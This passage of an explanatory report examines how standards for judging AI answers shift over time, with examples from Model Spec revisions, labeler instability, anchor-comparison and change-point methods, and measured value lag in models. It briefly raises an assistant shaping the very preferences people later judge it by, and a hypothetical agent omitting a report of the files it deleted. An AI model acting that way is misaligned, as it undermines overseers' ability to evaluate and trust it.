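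That advantage may be shrinking. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the October 2026 revision includes guidance on how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. An old comparison that includes only a single prompt doesn't show what the user told the assistant the week before, so someone who judges it again can't fully apply the new guidance.

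A diagnosis applies to one patient, but a preference ranks two answers against each other, so many old preferences survive a change of standard. Suppose a labeler preferred a curt refusal over instructions for theft. The refusal still wins under a new rule that favors fuller, more helpful refusals, because the instructions are worse under both rules. Although the label is still correct, training on the pair still rewards the curt refusal. Relabeling can't correct this, because the record doesn't contain the kind of answer that would now win. The developer has to produce new answers and collect new comparisons.

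The largest difference is in checking whether a new standard is better than the old one. A patient's death is the same event under every definition of sepsis, so researchers can compare two definitions by how well each identifies the patients who go on to die. The check is imperfect, because criteria that require failing organs may predict death well partly because they identify patients late, which is one of the complaints about Sepsis-3. Still, it gives both sides in a dispute over definitions something to measure.

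Assistants have a check of this kind for some tasks, such as writing code, which either runs or fails, but they have none for tone and little for caution. User ratings can't provide one, because they measure approval, which is the thing in question. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, also argues against judging an AI system's conduct by its eventual consequences. He imagines a system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. People at the time would reasonably have approved. If Transformers later caused severe harm, the same act would fail a test based on consequences, and it isn't clear how long one should wait before applying the test. Großmann would judge the system by a target fixed in advance, much as courts judge negligence by what a person could have known at the time.

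He adds that an assistant may influence the preferences and values by which people later judge it, which he calls "performative target shift". Medicine has a weaker form of this problem. A new definition of sepsis can change which patients doctors treat, and therefore how many die, but it doesn't change people's view that death is bad. If people are happier with an assistant after a change of standard, its developer can't be sure whether the standard improved or people got used to it.

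### The revisions of the Model Spec

Written standards are the part of an assistant's training that most resembles a diagnosis, because they have publication dates and anyone can compare an old version with a new one. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) report in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers around the world have begun to publish such documents, although little independent guidance exists for writing them.

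OpenAI has published at least seven versions of its Model Spec. The dates below come from its release notes, its 2024 announcement (to which it later added a note on the second version), and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which introduced the latest version.

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| May 8, 2024 | First draft, with broad objectives, rules and default behaviors |
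| February 12, 2025 | More emphasis on customization, transparency and the freedom to explore and debate ideas |
| September 12, 2025 | New order of authority among instructions, principles for models that take actions, new style of refusal |
| October 27, 2025 | Guidance on delusions and mania, section on users' ties to other people |
| December 18, 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| August 18, 2026 | Clearer handling of false premises, new section on capabilities and limits, removal of guidance for older kinds of model |
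| October 29, 2026 | Reorganization around five values, changes to some defaults, removal of most guidance on style |

The five values in the latest version are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

Medicine took 25 years to produce three definitions of sepsis. OpenAI produced these seven versions in two and a half years, so a preference dataset that takes a year to collect can easily span several of them. But most revisions probably change few verdicts. The principles for teenagers, for example, don't affect a comparison of two answers to an adult's question about tax. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the October 2026 text with its predecessor line by line and found the two "philosophically and practically similar", despite the new structure. The sepsis definitions also overlapped, and training on the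 old one did little harm to the ranking of patients. An assistant trained under an older Spec could likewise do well on average but fail on the few topics where the rules changed.

Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. If he is right, the examples will do little to help a labeler decide whether an old verdict still holds.

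Frequent revision also complicates comparisons between models, because an older model can lose points for following the rules it was trained on. OpenAI has tested models of different ages against the Spec and found that newer ones comply better. It believes most of the improvement is real but acknowledges a small effect from measuring older models against more recent policies.

### Anthropic's new constitution

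Anthropic published the first constitution for its Claude models in May 2023 and replaced it on January 21, 2026. *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes the change as a move away from training the model to follow a simple list. According to *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (SiliconANGLE, 2026), one reason was that Claude struggled to apply the older guidelines to situations they didn't cover. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the new text relies more on reasoning from principles but keeps some absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons.

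Sepsis-3 also replaced one idea of a condition with another, but it came with a score that doctors could calculate. A constitution that relies on explained principles has no such score. Its date is as clear as a medical guideline's, but finding out which old judgments it overturns means thinking through each pair. Its prohibitions are easier to apply, though they probably overturn few judgments, since earlier labelers are unlikely to have favored help with biological weapons.

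*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models as authors. Models trained on an earlier standard therefore helped write the next one, and nothing like this happened in the history of sepsis.

Anthropic wrote its constitution for mainline, general-access models and notes that some specialized models don't fully fit it. A judgment collected for a specialized model could be right for that model and wrong for a general one on the same day, much as American hospitals have used two definitions of septic shock.

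### Two rules that changed

OpenAI's first Model Spec included an example in which a user asks for tips on getting away with shoplifting, and the ideal response was "I can't help with that." In September 2025, the company changed its preferred refusal style to "safe completion", which it expected to produce "more helpful and transparent model responses around safety boundaries".

Suppose a labeler sees the shoplifting question with two answers. Answer A is the five-word refusal. Answer B also declines, but it explains that it won't help with theft and offers to look for food banks or emergency aid if the user is short of money. In 2024, a labeler following the Spec would have had good reason to choose A, because it matched the ideal response word for word. After September 2025, B is the better answer. The question, the answers and the legality of shoplifting haven't changed, so this is a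 definition shift.

OpenAI's old text left some room for doubt because it contrasted the five-word refusal only with an answer that listed shoplifting methods, not with a fuller refusal. It also asked the assistant to be as helpful as possible without overstepping, and a labeler in 2024 could have chosen B for that reason. Real judgments from that year would probably favor A, but not unanimously.

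The second rule concerns agents, which are assistants that take actions such as editing or deleting files. Since September 2025, OpenAI has asked them to "minimize and disclose irreversible actions". In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gives each instruction a level of authority. Root rules "cannot be overridden by system messages, developers or users", but users can explicitly override user-level defaults. Mowshowitz found that, in October 2026, OpenAI moved this rule on side effects from the root level down to "a user-level principle".

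A user might tell an agent to delete the old drafts in a folder and not to report what it removed. One agent deletes the drafts and lists them anyway, and another deletes them and reports only that it has finished. The first agent did better if the duty to disclose is a root rule, because the user can't waive it. If the duty is a user-level default, the user's explicit request overrides it and the second agent did better.

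This reversal is less certain than the one about shoplifting. Mowshowitz reports an assessment by Opus, one of Anthropic's models, that the change has no practical effect given what users could already do. On that reading, the user's request already determined the verdict under the old rule, so no label changes. A revised text shows that a standard may have changed, but someone still has to work out whether the change affects any particular verdict.

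### Documents, instructions and tastes

The verdict on a pair of answers can change with the company's document, the instructions it gives to labelers, or what labelers and users themselves approve of, and these don't change together.

OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behavior up to three months ahead, and it warns that training may lag behind an update. The Spec can also be updated after the models change. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-5 Instant model to recognize and support people in distress, with advice from mental health experts. The Spec's expanded guidance on mental health followed on October 27, so using the Spec to date the model's change would place it more than three weeks late.

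Labelers normally work from instructions, which can differ from the public document. When OpenAI introduced the Model Spec, it said it intended to use the text as guidelines for the researchers and trainers who work on human feedback, and it has also said that the public version may not include every detail. The InstructGPT researchers changed their labeling instructions repeatedly within a single project, before any Model Spec existed. A new document affects the data only after someone has turned it into instructions and labelers have learned them. Anthropic can shorten this process because, as Azar reports, it uses its constitution directly in training to help rank responses.

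People's tastes can change even when neither text does. Between December 2025 and August 2026, OpenAI's release notes list no revisions of the Model Spec but five changes to the style of its Instant models. In January OpenAI made the default personality more conversational, and in February it made responses "more measured and grounded in tone". In March it cut unnecessary caveats, a change it attributes directly to user feedback, and then teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…". In May it reduced overly long answers and bullet points.

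These updates are weak evidence that tastes had changed. Users may have disliked teasing phrases from the start, in which case OpenAI was correcting a fault in the model, or they may have liked them at first and grown tired of them. The release notes don't show which happened, but either way the company's view of a good answer changed several times under one version of the Spec.

The record of judgments is confusing when the labelers' own taste, the document and the labelers' instructions change at different times. In the invented example below, labelers judge the shoplifting pair over 16 months, with the same number of judgments in each period. They begin to dislike the five-word refusal, A, in May 2025. The document changes in September, and the labelers receive new instructions the following January.

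| Period | Document favors | Instructions favor | Labelers' own taste favors | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to April 2025 | A | A | A | 90% |
| May to mid-September 2025 | A | A | B | 60% |
| Mid-September to December 2025 | B | A | B | 60% |
| January to April 2026 | B | B | B | 10% |

The share of judgments favoring A falls in May, when nobody has published anything, and again in January, when the labelers get their new instructions. It doesn't change when the new document appears. If a developer divided its data at the document's publication date, both parts would include a period in which 60% of judgments favored A.

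A vote for A in October 2025 is also hard to classify. It was correct until January and then became outdated if the instructions are the standard, but it was wrong from the start if the document is. A developer has to decide which of the three to treat as the standard before it can remove outdated labels.

If the developer pools all the judgments, 55% favor A. The best-fitting reward difference is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about +0.20, so the reward model still scores the curt refusal slightly higher. By then the document, the instructions and the labelers' own taste all favor the other answer.

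According to Newsroom America, the October 2026 revision of the document removes most of OpenAI's detailed style guidance and lets style adapt to what people prefer. It keeps firmer defaults for matters such as objectivity, where a model shouldn't guess which view a user wants to hear. Mowshowitz points out that the deleted material included sections on loving humanity and being curious, and he objects that these were never mere style. Where OpenAI has removed a written rule, no dated revision will record a later change in what people like.

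## How can one tell that the standard has moved, and when?

If people's standards change and nobody publishes a revision, a developer can find out only by having people judge answers again. Companies often monitor a model in use by checking whether its inputs still resemble the training data. This check can detect an input shift but not a pure definition shift, in which requests and answers stay the same and only people's judgments of the answers change.

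Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested four monitors on 1.37 million loans from the American lender Lending Club, covering 11 years. The monitors tracked the applicants' details, the model's scores and two measures of how confident its predictions were. Solozobov then altered the data to imitate different kinds of change. The readings moved when the applicants' details were altered, but none moved in any period when only the outcomes were altered, so that applicants with the same details repaid or defaulted at different rates. This was inevitable because the monitors don't use the outcomes, and the same is true of every monitor built this way.

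Watching inputs can also cause false alarms. Solozobov cites a study of supply chain models in which every statistical test found a highly significant change in the inputs, though none of the changes mattered in practice.

A lender eventually learns who repaid, even if it takes one to three years. No such event shows an AI developer whether a warning about rice was useful or just padding, so someone has to ask people. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) calls it unrealistic to label every case a working system meets, and describes methods that need labels for only some. For an assistant, that means collecting new human judgments on a sample of answers. An AI judge is a poor substitute for people because it learned from earlier judgments and may still apply the old standard.

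### How often do people change their answers anyway?

New judgments will differ from old ones even when no standard has changed, because people don't always answer the same question the same way. The kidney-allocation study by Keswani and colleagues measured how often this happens. In each session, participants made 60 choices between two hypothetical patients described by eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of children and past violent crimes. Six of these choices appeared twice in every session, in shuffled order so that participants wouldn't remember them. The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions within about two weeks.

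The researchers define response stability as the share of times a person gives their own most common answer to a repeated comparison. Someone who sees the same two patients ten times and picks the same one eight times has a response stability of 0.8. On average, people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time. They were most consistent when nearly all the features favored one patient and less consistent when some features favored one patient and some favored the other.

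A separate measure, model stability, concerns the rule behind the choices. For each person and session, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model that predicts the choices from the patients' features. They then had the models from two sessions predict the person's choices on 10,000 random pairs of patients, and corrected the agreement between them for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

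If the two models agree on 80% of the pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, their chance-corrected agreement is 0.6. Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. Splitting the participants at the median of each measure gave four groups, which seemed to change in different ways.

| Answers | Models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
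| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but began by weighing more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Weighed many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Weighed many features and changed how much each one counted |

The last pattern may partly result from the method. Each session's model is based on only 60 answers, so a person who decides the hard cases almost at random will get a different model each time without having changed their mind. The measure of how much the weights changed also adds up the changes from session to session, so it cannot fall.

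Instability made people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a separate model for each person, the average error rate was 0.16 higher in the least stable group than in the most stable one. With a single GPT-2 language model trained on everyone's answers, the gap was only 0.05, but that model made more errors than the individual models in all four groups. For the least stable participants, the individual models also tended to get worse with time after training.

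Suppose by the fifth session a participant looks only at how many years of life a transplant would add. They may have concluded that nothing else should count, or they may be tired and taking a shortcut, and their choices would be the same either way. Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend also asking people for their reasons. Reasons are imperfect evidence too, since participants' accounts of their priorities sometimes differed from those the models inferred.

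The five sessions took just over eight days on average, so the study measures short-term instability and can't show how standards change over years. Its participants were also laypeople deciding about imaginary patients. The study is most useful to developers as a baseline, because a labeler who reverses 15% of their verdicts after two years might have reversed at least as many after a week.

### Unstable ratings of AI answers

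People's ratings of AI models' answers are unstable too. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines two datasets in which people scored answers on a 100-point scale. In one, PRISM, a participant rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Among 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person, 19.9% had scores at least 15 points apart.

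The figure for the other dataset, PluriHarms, was 35.7%, but this overstates the problem. People rated how harmful various requests were, and the figure comes from only seven pairs of similar requests. In four of those pairs, one request was more harmful than the other, so some difference in score was right. In the three pairs where both requests meant the same thing, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

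Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many such answers don't express a preference. They cite research from 1964 in which people who answered the same political questions months apart gave nearly random answers on several issues. They also classified 44 cases from PRISM in which someone gave clearly different scores to identical exchanges, and attributed 25 to having no opinion and 14 to forming one on the spot. This split is uncertain because it depends partly on the researchers' view of what people could have an opinion about. They judged, for example, that people couldn't have one about simple greetings.

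Practice also changes judgments. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labeled techniques of social influence, then labeled the same items again after a long period of similar work. Their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.442, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Experts averaged 0.514 and others 0.394. Some of the changes may have been improvements, since people who learned from the work would label some items differently.

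Fatigue and boredom are easier to identify when a task has correct answers. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) used a dataset in which each person labeled 200 images in one session. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but for 18 people it fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of the session. The correct labels hadn't changed, so these people were making more mistakes. Preference data have no correct labels to check against, so the same decline in a labeler's care could look like a change in taste.

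### Judging the same answers again

OpenAI's 2020 summarization project included a simple check for changing standards. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes "labeler drift" as a gradual change in labelers' criteria, which could happen as new people join or existing ones gain practice. In most batches of work, the researchers included comparisons between summaries by a baseline model and summaries by people. They tracked how often labelers preferred one source to the other and found that the rate stayed roughly constant, within noise.

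This is modest evidence of stability. The check compared summaries from the same two sources each time, but not the same summaries. A single average could also hide opposite changes, for example if labelers came to care more about accuracy and less about style. And the researchers were training labelers throughout the project to agree with them, which would tend to keep the standard stable.

A stricter check uses anchor comparisons, which are fixed pairs of answers that labelers judge again at intervals. A developer could proceed as follows:

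1. Choose several hundred pairs of answers on topics where a change would matter. The answers should differ in ways that people have opinions about, since two versions of a greeting will mostly produce noise.
2. Mix the pairs unmarked into labelers' ordinary work at regular intervals. Record who judged each pair, when, and under which version of the instructions.
3. When new labelers join, have them judge the same pairs as the existing labelers in the same weeks.
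4. Search the dated results for the point where one set of preferences before it and another after it fit the data best.

The net change in verdicts is better evidence that a standard has moved than the number of labelers who changed their answers. Suppose 100 labelers judge a pair twice, a year apart, and 30 of them give a different answer the second time. If 15 switched from A to B and 15 from B to A, the share favoring A is unchanged, and ordinary instability can explain the result. If 25 switched from A to B and only 5 from B to A, the share favoring A has fallen by 20 points, which suggests that the standard moved.

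Comparing existing and new labelers where they overlap shows whether opinions changed or only the mix of labelers did. In the invented example below, the share of judgments favoring the more cautious answer falls from 62% to 52% in a quarter when half the labelers are new.

| Explanation | Existing labelers | New labelers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the people changed | 62% | 42% | 52% |
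| The standard changed for all | 52% | 52% | 52% |

In the first case the developer has to decide whose judgment it wants, while in the second all the labelers no longer give the old verdict. Developers can't always tell the two cases apart later from existing records. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) notes that preference datasets often include the time of each judgment but identify the labelers less reliably.

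An overall average can also miss a change on a single topic. Suppose a developer has 500 anchor pairs, 25 on each of 20 topics, and collects one judgment of each pair per quarter. On one topic, the share of judgments favoring the cautious answer drops from 75% to 25%. The overall share falls by only 2.5 points, which is less than one standard error (the typical size of chance variation). Within the topic, the fall is about four standard errors. Checking each topic separately would detect the change, but 20 tests at the usual 5% level would also produce an average of one false alarm per round, so the developer would need a stricter threshold of about three standard errors.

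### How many judgments does it take?

Small changes require many judgments. Suppose a developer shows labelers pairs that already have a recorded verdict, and 75% of their new judgments match it. The match isn't perfect even under an unchanged standard, because labelers often disagree. The developer wants to know whether the rate has since fallen to 70%. The number of judgments needed in each period is approximately

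n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of cases in which nothing has changed. The value 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. With rates of 0.75 and 0.70, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.3975 / 0.0025, or about 1,250 judgments per period.

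| Fall in agreement | Judgments needed per period |
|---|---|
| 75% to 73% | about 7,550 |
| 75% to 70% | about 1,250 |
| 75% to 65% | about 330 |

If agreement with the recorded verdicts falls from 75% to 70% because labelers have reversed their view of some pairs, they have reversed it on one pair in ten. On those pairs, the share of judgments matching the recorded verdict drops from 75% to 25%, so the overall rate is 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 25% = 70%. A check with a few hundred judgments per period could easily miss this fall, even though a tenth of the old labels would be outdated.

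Having the same people judge the same pairs in both periods can reduce the number of pairs needed. Suppose 15% of the verdicts change between the two rounds, with 10% moving away from the recorded verdict and 5% moving toward it. Agreement with the recorded verdicts again falls by five points, but about 470 pairs judged in each round would now be enough, because people's lasting differences in taste cancel out. The reduction is smaller if people are less consistent. The method also requires that the same labelers stay and don't remember what they chose.

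### Finding the date

Suppose each anchor comparison sets a cautious answer against a shorter one, and a developer collects 500 judgments per quarter. Over five quarters, the shares favoring the cautious answer are 62%, 61%, 63%, 52% and 51%. A change-point search tries every date at which a break could have occurred. For each date, it fits one model to the judgments before it and another to those after it, then measures how much better the two models fit the data than a single model does. In this simple case, each model is a single percentage.

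The usual measure of fit is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the judgments people made. A higher value means a better fit.

| Break after quarter | Share before | Share after | Difference in standard errors | Gain in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0% | 56.8% | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 61.5% | 55.3% | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 62.0% | 51.5% | 5.2 | 13.5 |
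| 4 | 59.5% | 51.0% | 3.4 | 5.9 |

The break after the third quarter fits best by a wide margin. The share falls by 10.5 points, from 62% of 1,500 judgments to 51.5% of 1,000. The standard error of that difference is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,500 + 0.515 × 0.485 / 1,000), or about 2 points, so the fall is about five standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a million trials.

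The other rows show why testing only one date isn't enough. Suppose a developer suspected a change after the second quarter because a new document came out then. They would find a difference of three standard errors and might conclude that the document caused it, when the difference arises only because the later group includes the low fourth and fifth quarters.

Two models always fit at least as well as one, so a search with no penalty for extra breaks would keep adding them. Li, Wang and Rinaldo (2022), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data*, fit a Bradley-Terry model to each period, add a fixed penalty per period, and choose the division with the best fit after penalties. Han and Lee (2024), in *Change Point Detection in Pairwise Comparison Data with Covariates*, derive their penalty from the idea that the best model gives the shortest complete description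 of the data. A break lengthens the description by adding a date and another set of preferences, so it must improve the fit enough to compensate. In the example, their formula requires a gain in fit of about 11.7. Only the break after the third quarter meets this threshold, and a second break would improve the fit by less than 0.2.

The quarterly figures can also narrow down the date. If the change had come halfway through the fourth quarter, that quarter's share would have been about 57%. It was 52%, so the change probably came near the start of the quarter. With the exact date of each judgment, one could test each day as a possible date for the change.

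Five standard errors may overstate the certainty, because the calculation treats all the judgments as independent. Suppose 20 labelers make 25 judgments each per quarter, and different people do the work before and after the break. If two judgments by the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 24 × 0.05), or about 1.5. The difference is then 3.5 standard errors, which is still strong evidence.

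Both methods also assume that preferences stay constant between sudden breaks, but tastes may change gradually. If the shares had fallen steadily, from 62% to 59.5%, 57%, 54.5% and 52%, a search without a penalty would pick out a date in the middle, with a difference of about three standard errors, even though nothing special had happened then. With Han and Lee's penalty, the search would find no break, and the developer could wrongly conclude that the standard was stable. A straight line fitted to the same figures would show a decline of 3.6 standard errors, so it makes sense to test for a trend as well as a break.

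### Dating a change in ordinary preference data

Developers already have large collections of dated comparisons, but searching them for a change point is much harder without anchors. Li and colleagues show that a break is easier to locate when the jump is large and the next break is far away. For a jump of a given size, their method needs an amount of data between breaks that grows roughly with the square of the number of items compared. That is manageable for 30 sports teams that play each other repeatedly, but in preference data nearly every comparison involves two new answers, so the number of items grows as fast as the data. Anchor comparisons avoid this by reusing the same few hundred answers.

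A developer could instead score answers by features such as length, tone and number of warnings, and then search for a date when the weight on warnings changed. In Han and Lee's model, an item's score is the sum of a part unique to the item and a part that depends on measurable features. Since most answers appear only once, the developer would have to rely on the features alone.

Han and Lee tested their method on simulated data and on National Basketball Association results, where the breaks it found matched significant events in the league's history. Preference data would be a harder test. The features that matter to readers may be difficult to measure, and a search could attribute a change to length when readers had grown tired of something else that long answers often contain.

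### False alarms

Measures that don't use fixed answers can change simply because models improve. When Meta built its Llama 2 assistants, released in 2023, it collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Over that time, labelers more often called the better answer "negligibly better" or said they were unsure, and less often called it "significantly better". Meta attributed this to newer versions of the model writing better answers, which made it harder to choose between them. Someone looking only at the ratings might instead conclude that labelers had become indifferent or careless.

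A reward model can look outdated when the share of close comparisons grows, even if no labeler has changed their standard. Meta's reward model for helpfulness predicted 80.7% of the choices when labelers found one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% when they saw almost no difference. In a test set made up of only these two kinds of comparison, the model's accuracy would drop from about 68% to 60% if the share of clear cases fell from half to a fifth. Meta also brought in more labelers and gave them longer conversations to judge as the project went on, so the batches differed in several ways.

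Anchor comparisons largely rule out a change in the answers as the reason labelers' judgments shifted, because the answers stay the same. But labelers who have spent a year reading better answers might judge the old ones by new expectations. A developer could regard that as a real change of standard, and the assistant's users would arguably share it.

A company can also shift its results by changing how it selects labelers. In the PluriHarms data, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests. If a company began screening out inconsistent labelers in July, its labels would suddenly become more cautious that month, even though no individual labeler had. OpenAI's summarization team measured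 quality by agreement with the researchers and dismissed its lowest-performing labelers during the project. Such selection can gradually bring the remaining group closer to the researchers' views.

Work schedules can have a similar effect on agreement. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), people judged the sentiment of tweets at different times. Agreement, measured on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.98 for tweets that everyone labeled within the same minute and 0.33 lower for those labeled more than a day apart. The average gap between labels for the same tweet grew from less than a day in the first two batches to more than 20 days by the seventh, and agreement fell as the gap grew. The study links the delays to pressure from the university calendar, which is plausible but difficult to separate from other differences between the batches. A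 developer who saw only the falling agreement might have mistaken it for a change in opinion.

Poor working conditions could even move the anchor results. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that sustained stress might push many labelers' choices in the same direction, so that collecting more judgments wouldn't remove the effect. They offer this as a hypothesis, and most public evidence of strain comes from people who review harmful content rather than compare answers. Testing it would require records of workload, breaks and previous tasks, which are usually missing. With such records, a developer could compare anchor judgments from the beginning and end of a shift. If the judgments differed as much within a day as between years, fatigue would be a better explanation than a new standard.

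### Evidence over several years

No published study appears to have had the same labelers judge the same pairs of answers over several years. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the most widely used preference datasets, people rarely rate the same answer more than once.

The nearest substitute is *PRISM-X* (2026), which in September 2025 resurveyed people who had taken part in the PRISM project in November 2023. They had originally described in their own words how they wanted an AI model to behave. Shown these descriptions almost two years later, 92.0% agreed or strongly agreed that they still reflected their preferences. Over the same period, the share who used AI language models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one fell from 19.4% to 2.1%.

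This counts against the idea that people's general wishes change quickly as they gain experience with assistants. But people can easily agree with their own earlier words, especially when those words are broad. Someone who asked for accurate and concise answers in 2023 could still want them in 2025, yet now reject an answer about rice that they once found concise enough. The participants' wishes also changed somewhat. Many had already asked for personalized answers in 2023, and personalization mattered more to them by 2025.

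## How old is the standard that a trained assistant holds?

A developer that knows people's standards have changed still has to find out how far behind its assistant is. The release date is a poor guide, because a model released in 2026 learned from decades of writing, and its preference data may include judgments from earlier projects. Outsiders can't see that data, but they can try to date the model by its answers. They give it questions from surveys conducted in different years and look for the year when people's answers best match the model's.

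### Placing a model on a map of values

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, did this with four models: Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The human answers came from the World Values Survey, which repeats many of its questions around the world in rounds called waves. The study covers 40 countries and four waves, with fieldwork from about 1999 to 2023. Fourteen of the countries took part in all four waves and the other 26 in three.

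The researchers turned each country's answers into a point on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which has two axes:

- Traditional versus secular-rational values. The questions cover the importance of God, national pride, respect for authority, abortion, and whether children should learn qualities such as obedience or independence.
- Survival versus self-expression values, or roughly a focus on security versus a focus on tolerance and participation. The questions cover happiness, trust in other people, signing petitions, homosexuality, and whether order and stable prices matter more than free speech and a say in government.

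To put the questions on a common scale, the researchers subtracted the average answer of all respondents and divided by the standard deviation. For example, people rated homosexuality from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), with an average of 3.58 and a standard deviation of 3.21. A country that averages 5.2 scores (5.2 − 3.58) / 3.21, or about +0.5, on that question. A country's position on an axis is the mean of its scores on that axis's questions. Most countries lie within 0.7 units of zero on each axis, and the average country is 0.40 units from the center of the map.

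The models had to estimate what share of a population would choose each answer. One version of the prompt described only "a population of adults", a second named the country, and a third named the country and the year of a survey. The researchers asked each model each question ten times and averaged the results. A model's implicit anchor year for a country is the year of the survey closest on the map to the answers it gave when the prompt named the country but no year.

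### The measured lag

All four models distinguished between countries fairly well. When the prompt named no country, their answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's latest surveyed position. Naming the country reduced the distance to between 0.15 and 0.24. Averaged over the models, this distance ranged from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand.

Daryani and colleagues measured the lag in 36 countries, leaving out four others whose values had barely changed. For each of the 36, they counted the years between the country's latest survey and the one that the model's answers matched best.

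| Model | Average lag in years (95% interval) | Median lag in years | Countries where the latest survey fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.5 (2.6 to 6.6) | 0 | 20 of 36 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.7 (2.6 to 7.0) | 0 | 21 of 36 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 (4.0 to 8.1) | 5.5 | 15 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 (4.9 to 9.3) | 6.0 | 13 of 36 |

Gemini and Qwen matched the latest survey in most countries, so their average lag comes from the minority of countries where an older survey fitted better. The lag is measured back from each country's latest survey, which took place between 2017 and 2023, not from 2026. For a country last surveyed in 2018, a seven-year lag means an anchor year of 2011.

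Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, had reported what looks like the opposite. On average, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 both matched the latest wave best. The researchers gave each model 75 questions that appeared in all of the last three waves and compared its answers with those from a small group of countries that the models already matched reasonably well.

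The two findings are compatible because one is the average fit across countries and the other is the best-fitting survey wave for each country. This invented example compares a model with three countries whose last two surveys were six years apart.

| Country | Distance to latest survey | Distance to previous survey | Closest survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.10 | 0.30 | Latest |
| Y | 0.20 | 0.17 | Previous |
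| Z | 0.21 | 0.18 | Previous |
| Average | 0.17 | 0.22 | Latest |

The model is closest to the latest survey on average because it is so much closer to it in country X. In the other two countries it is closer to the previous survey, which gives an average lag of four years. Daryani and colleagues found both patterns in their data. Claude's answers were on average 0.180 units from the latest surveys, 0.184 from the ones before and 0.227 from the ones before those, but the latest survey was the closest in only 13 countries.

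### Change over time

Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt made almost no difference, changing the average distance to the surveyed position by less than 0.01 units for every model. Daryani and colleagues point out that a large change was unlikely, since a prompt with no year and a prompt with a recent year refer to roughly the same period. Still, if the models had current information about each country and merely defaulted to older information, naming the year should have corrected the lag.

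Naming earlier years changed the answers, usually in the right general direction but not far enough. Across the ten countries whose values had moved in a clear direction, Claude reproduced a median of 45% of the real movement, Gemini 56%, GPT-5.5 58% and Qwen 68%. In the four countries whose values had barely changed, all the models showed more movement than the surveys did.

This suggests that the models partly apply a general trend toward secular and self-expression values instead of following each country's history. To test this, the researchers compared each model's changes between survey waves with the country's real changes, then shuffled the model's changes into the wrong periods. Shuffling should worsen the match if the model has information about when a country changed. The match clearly worsened for Gemini and only just for Claude, while the effect for GPT-5.5 and Qwen was too small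 to distinguish from chance. GPT-5.5 also passed in the 14 countries with four surveys, where the test is more sensitive.

The six countries that changed direction (India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe) are a harder test, because a general trend can't predict a reversal. The researchers counted a reversal as reproduced if the model's path turned by at least 120 degrees at the right survey and covered at least half the real distance around the turn. Only 4 of the 24 combinations of model and country met both conditions. Claude's path for Zimbabwe, for example, turned by 150 degrees at the right survey but covered only 19% of the distance.

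### How much of the lag is real?

The average lag overstates how far behind the models are, because a lag can't be negative. If a model's answers for a country are slightly off in a random direction, the closest survey may be an older one but can't be newer than the latest, so these errors raise the average instead of cancelling out. Choosing a survey at random for each country would give an average lag of about eight years and pick the latest survey in about 11 of the 36 countries. Claude does only slightly better, with an average lag of seven years and the latest survey in 13 countries.

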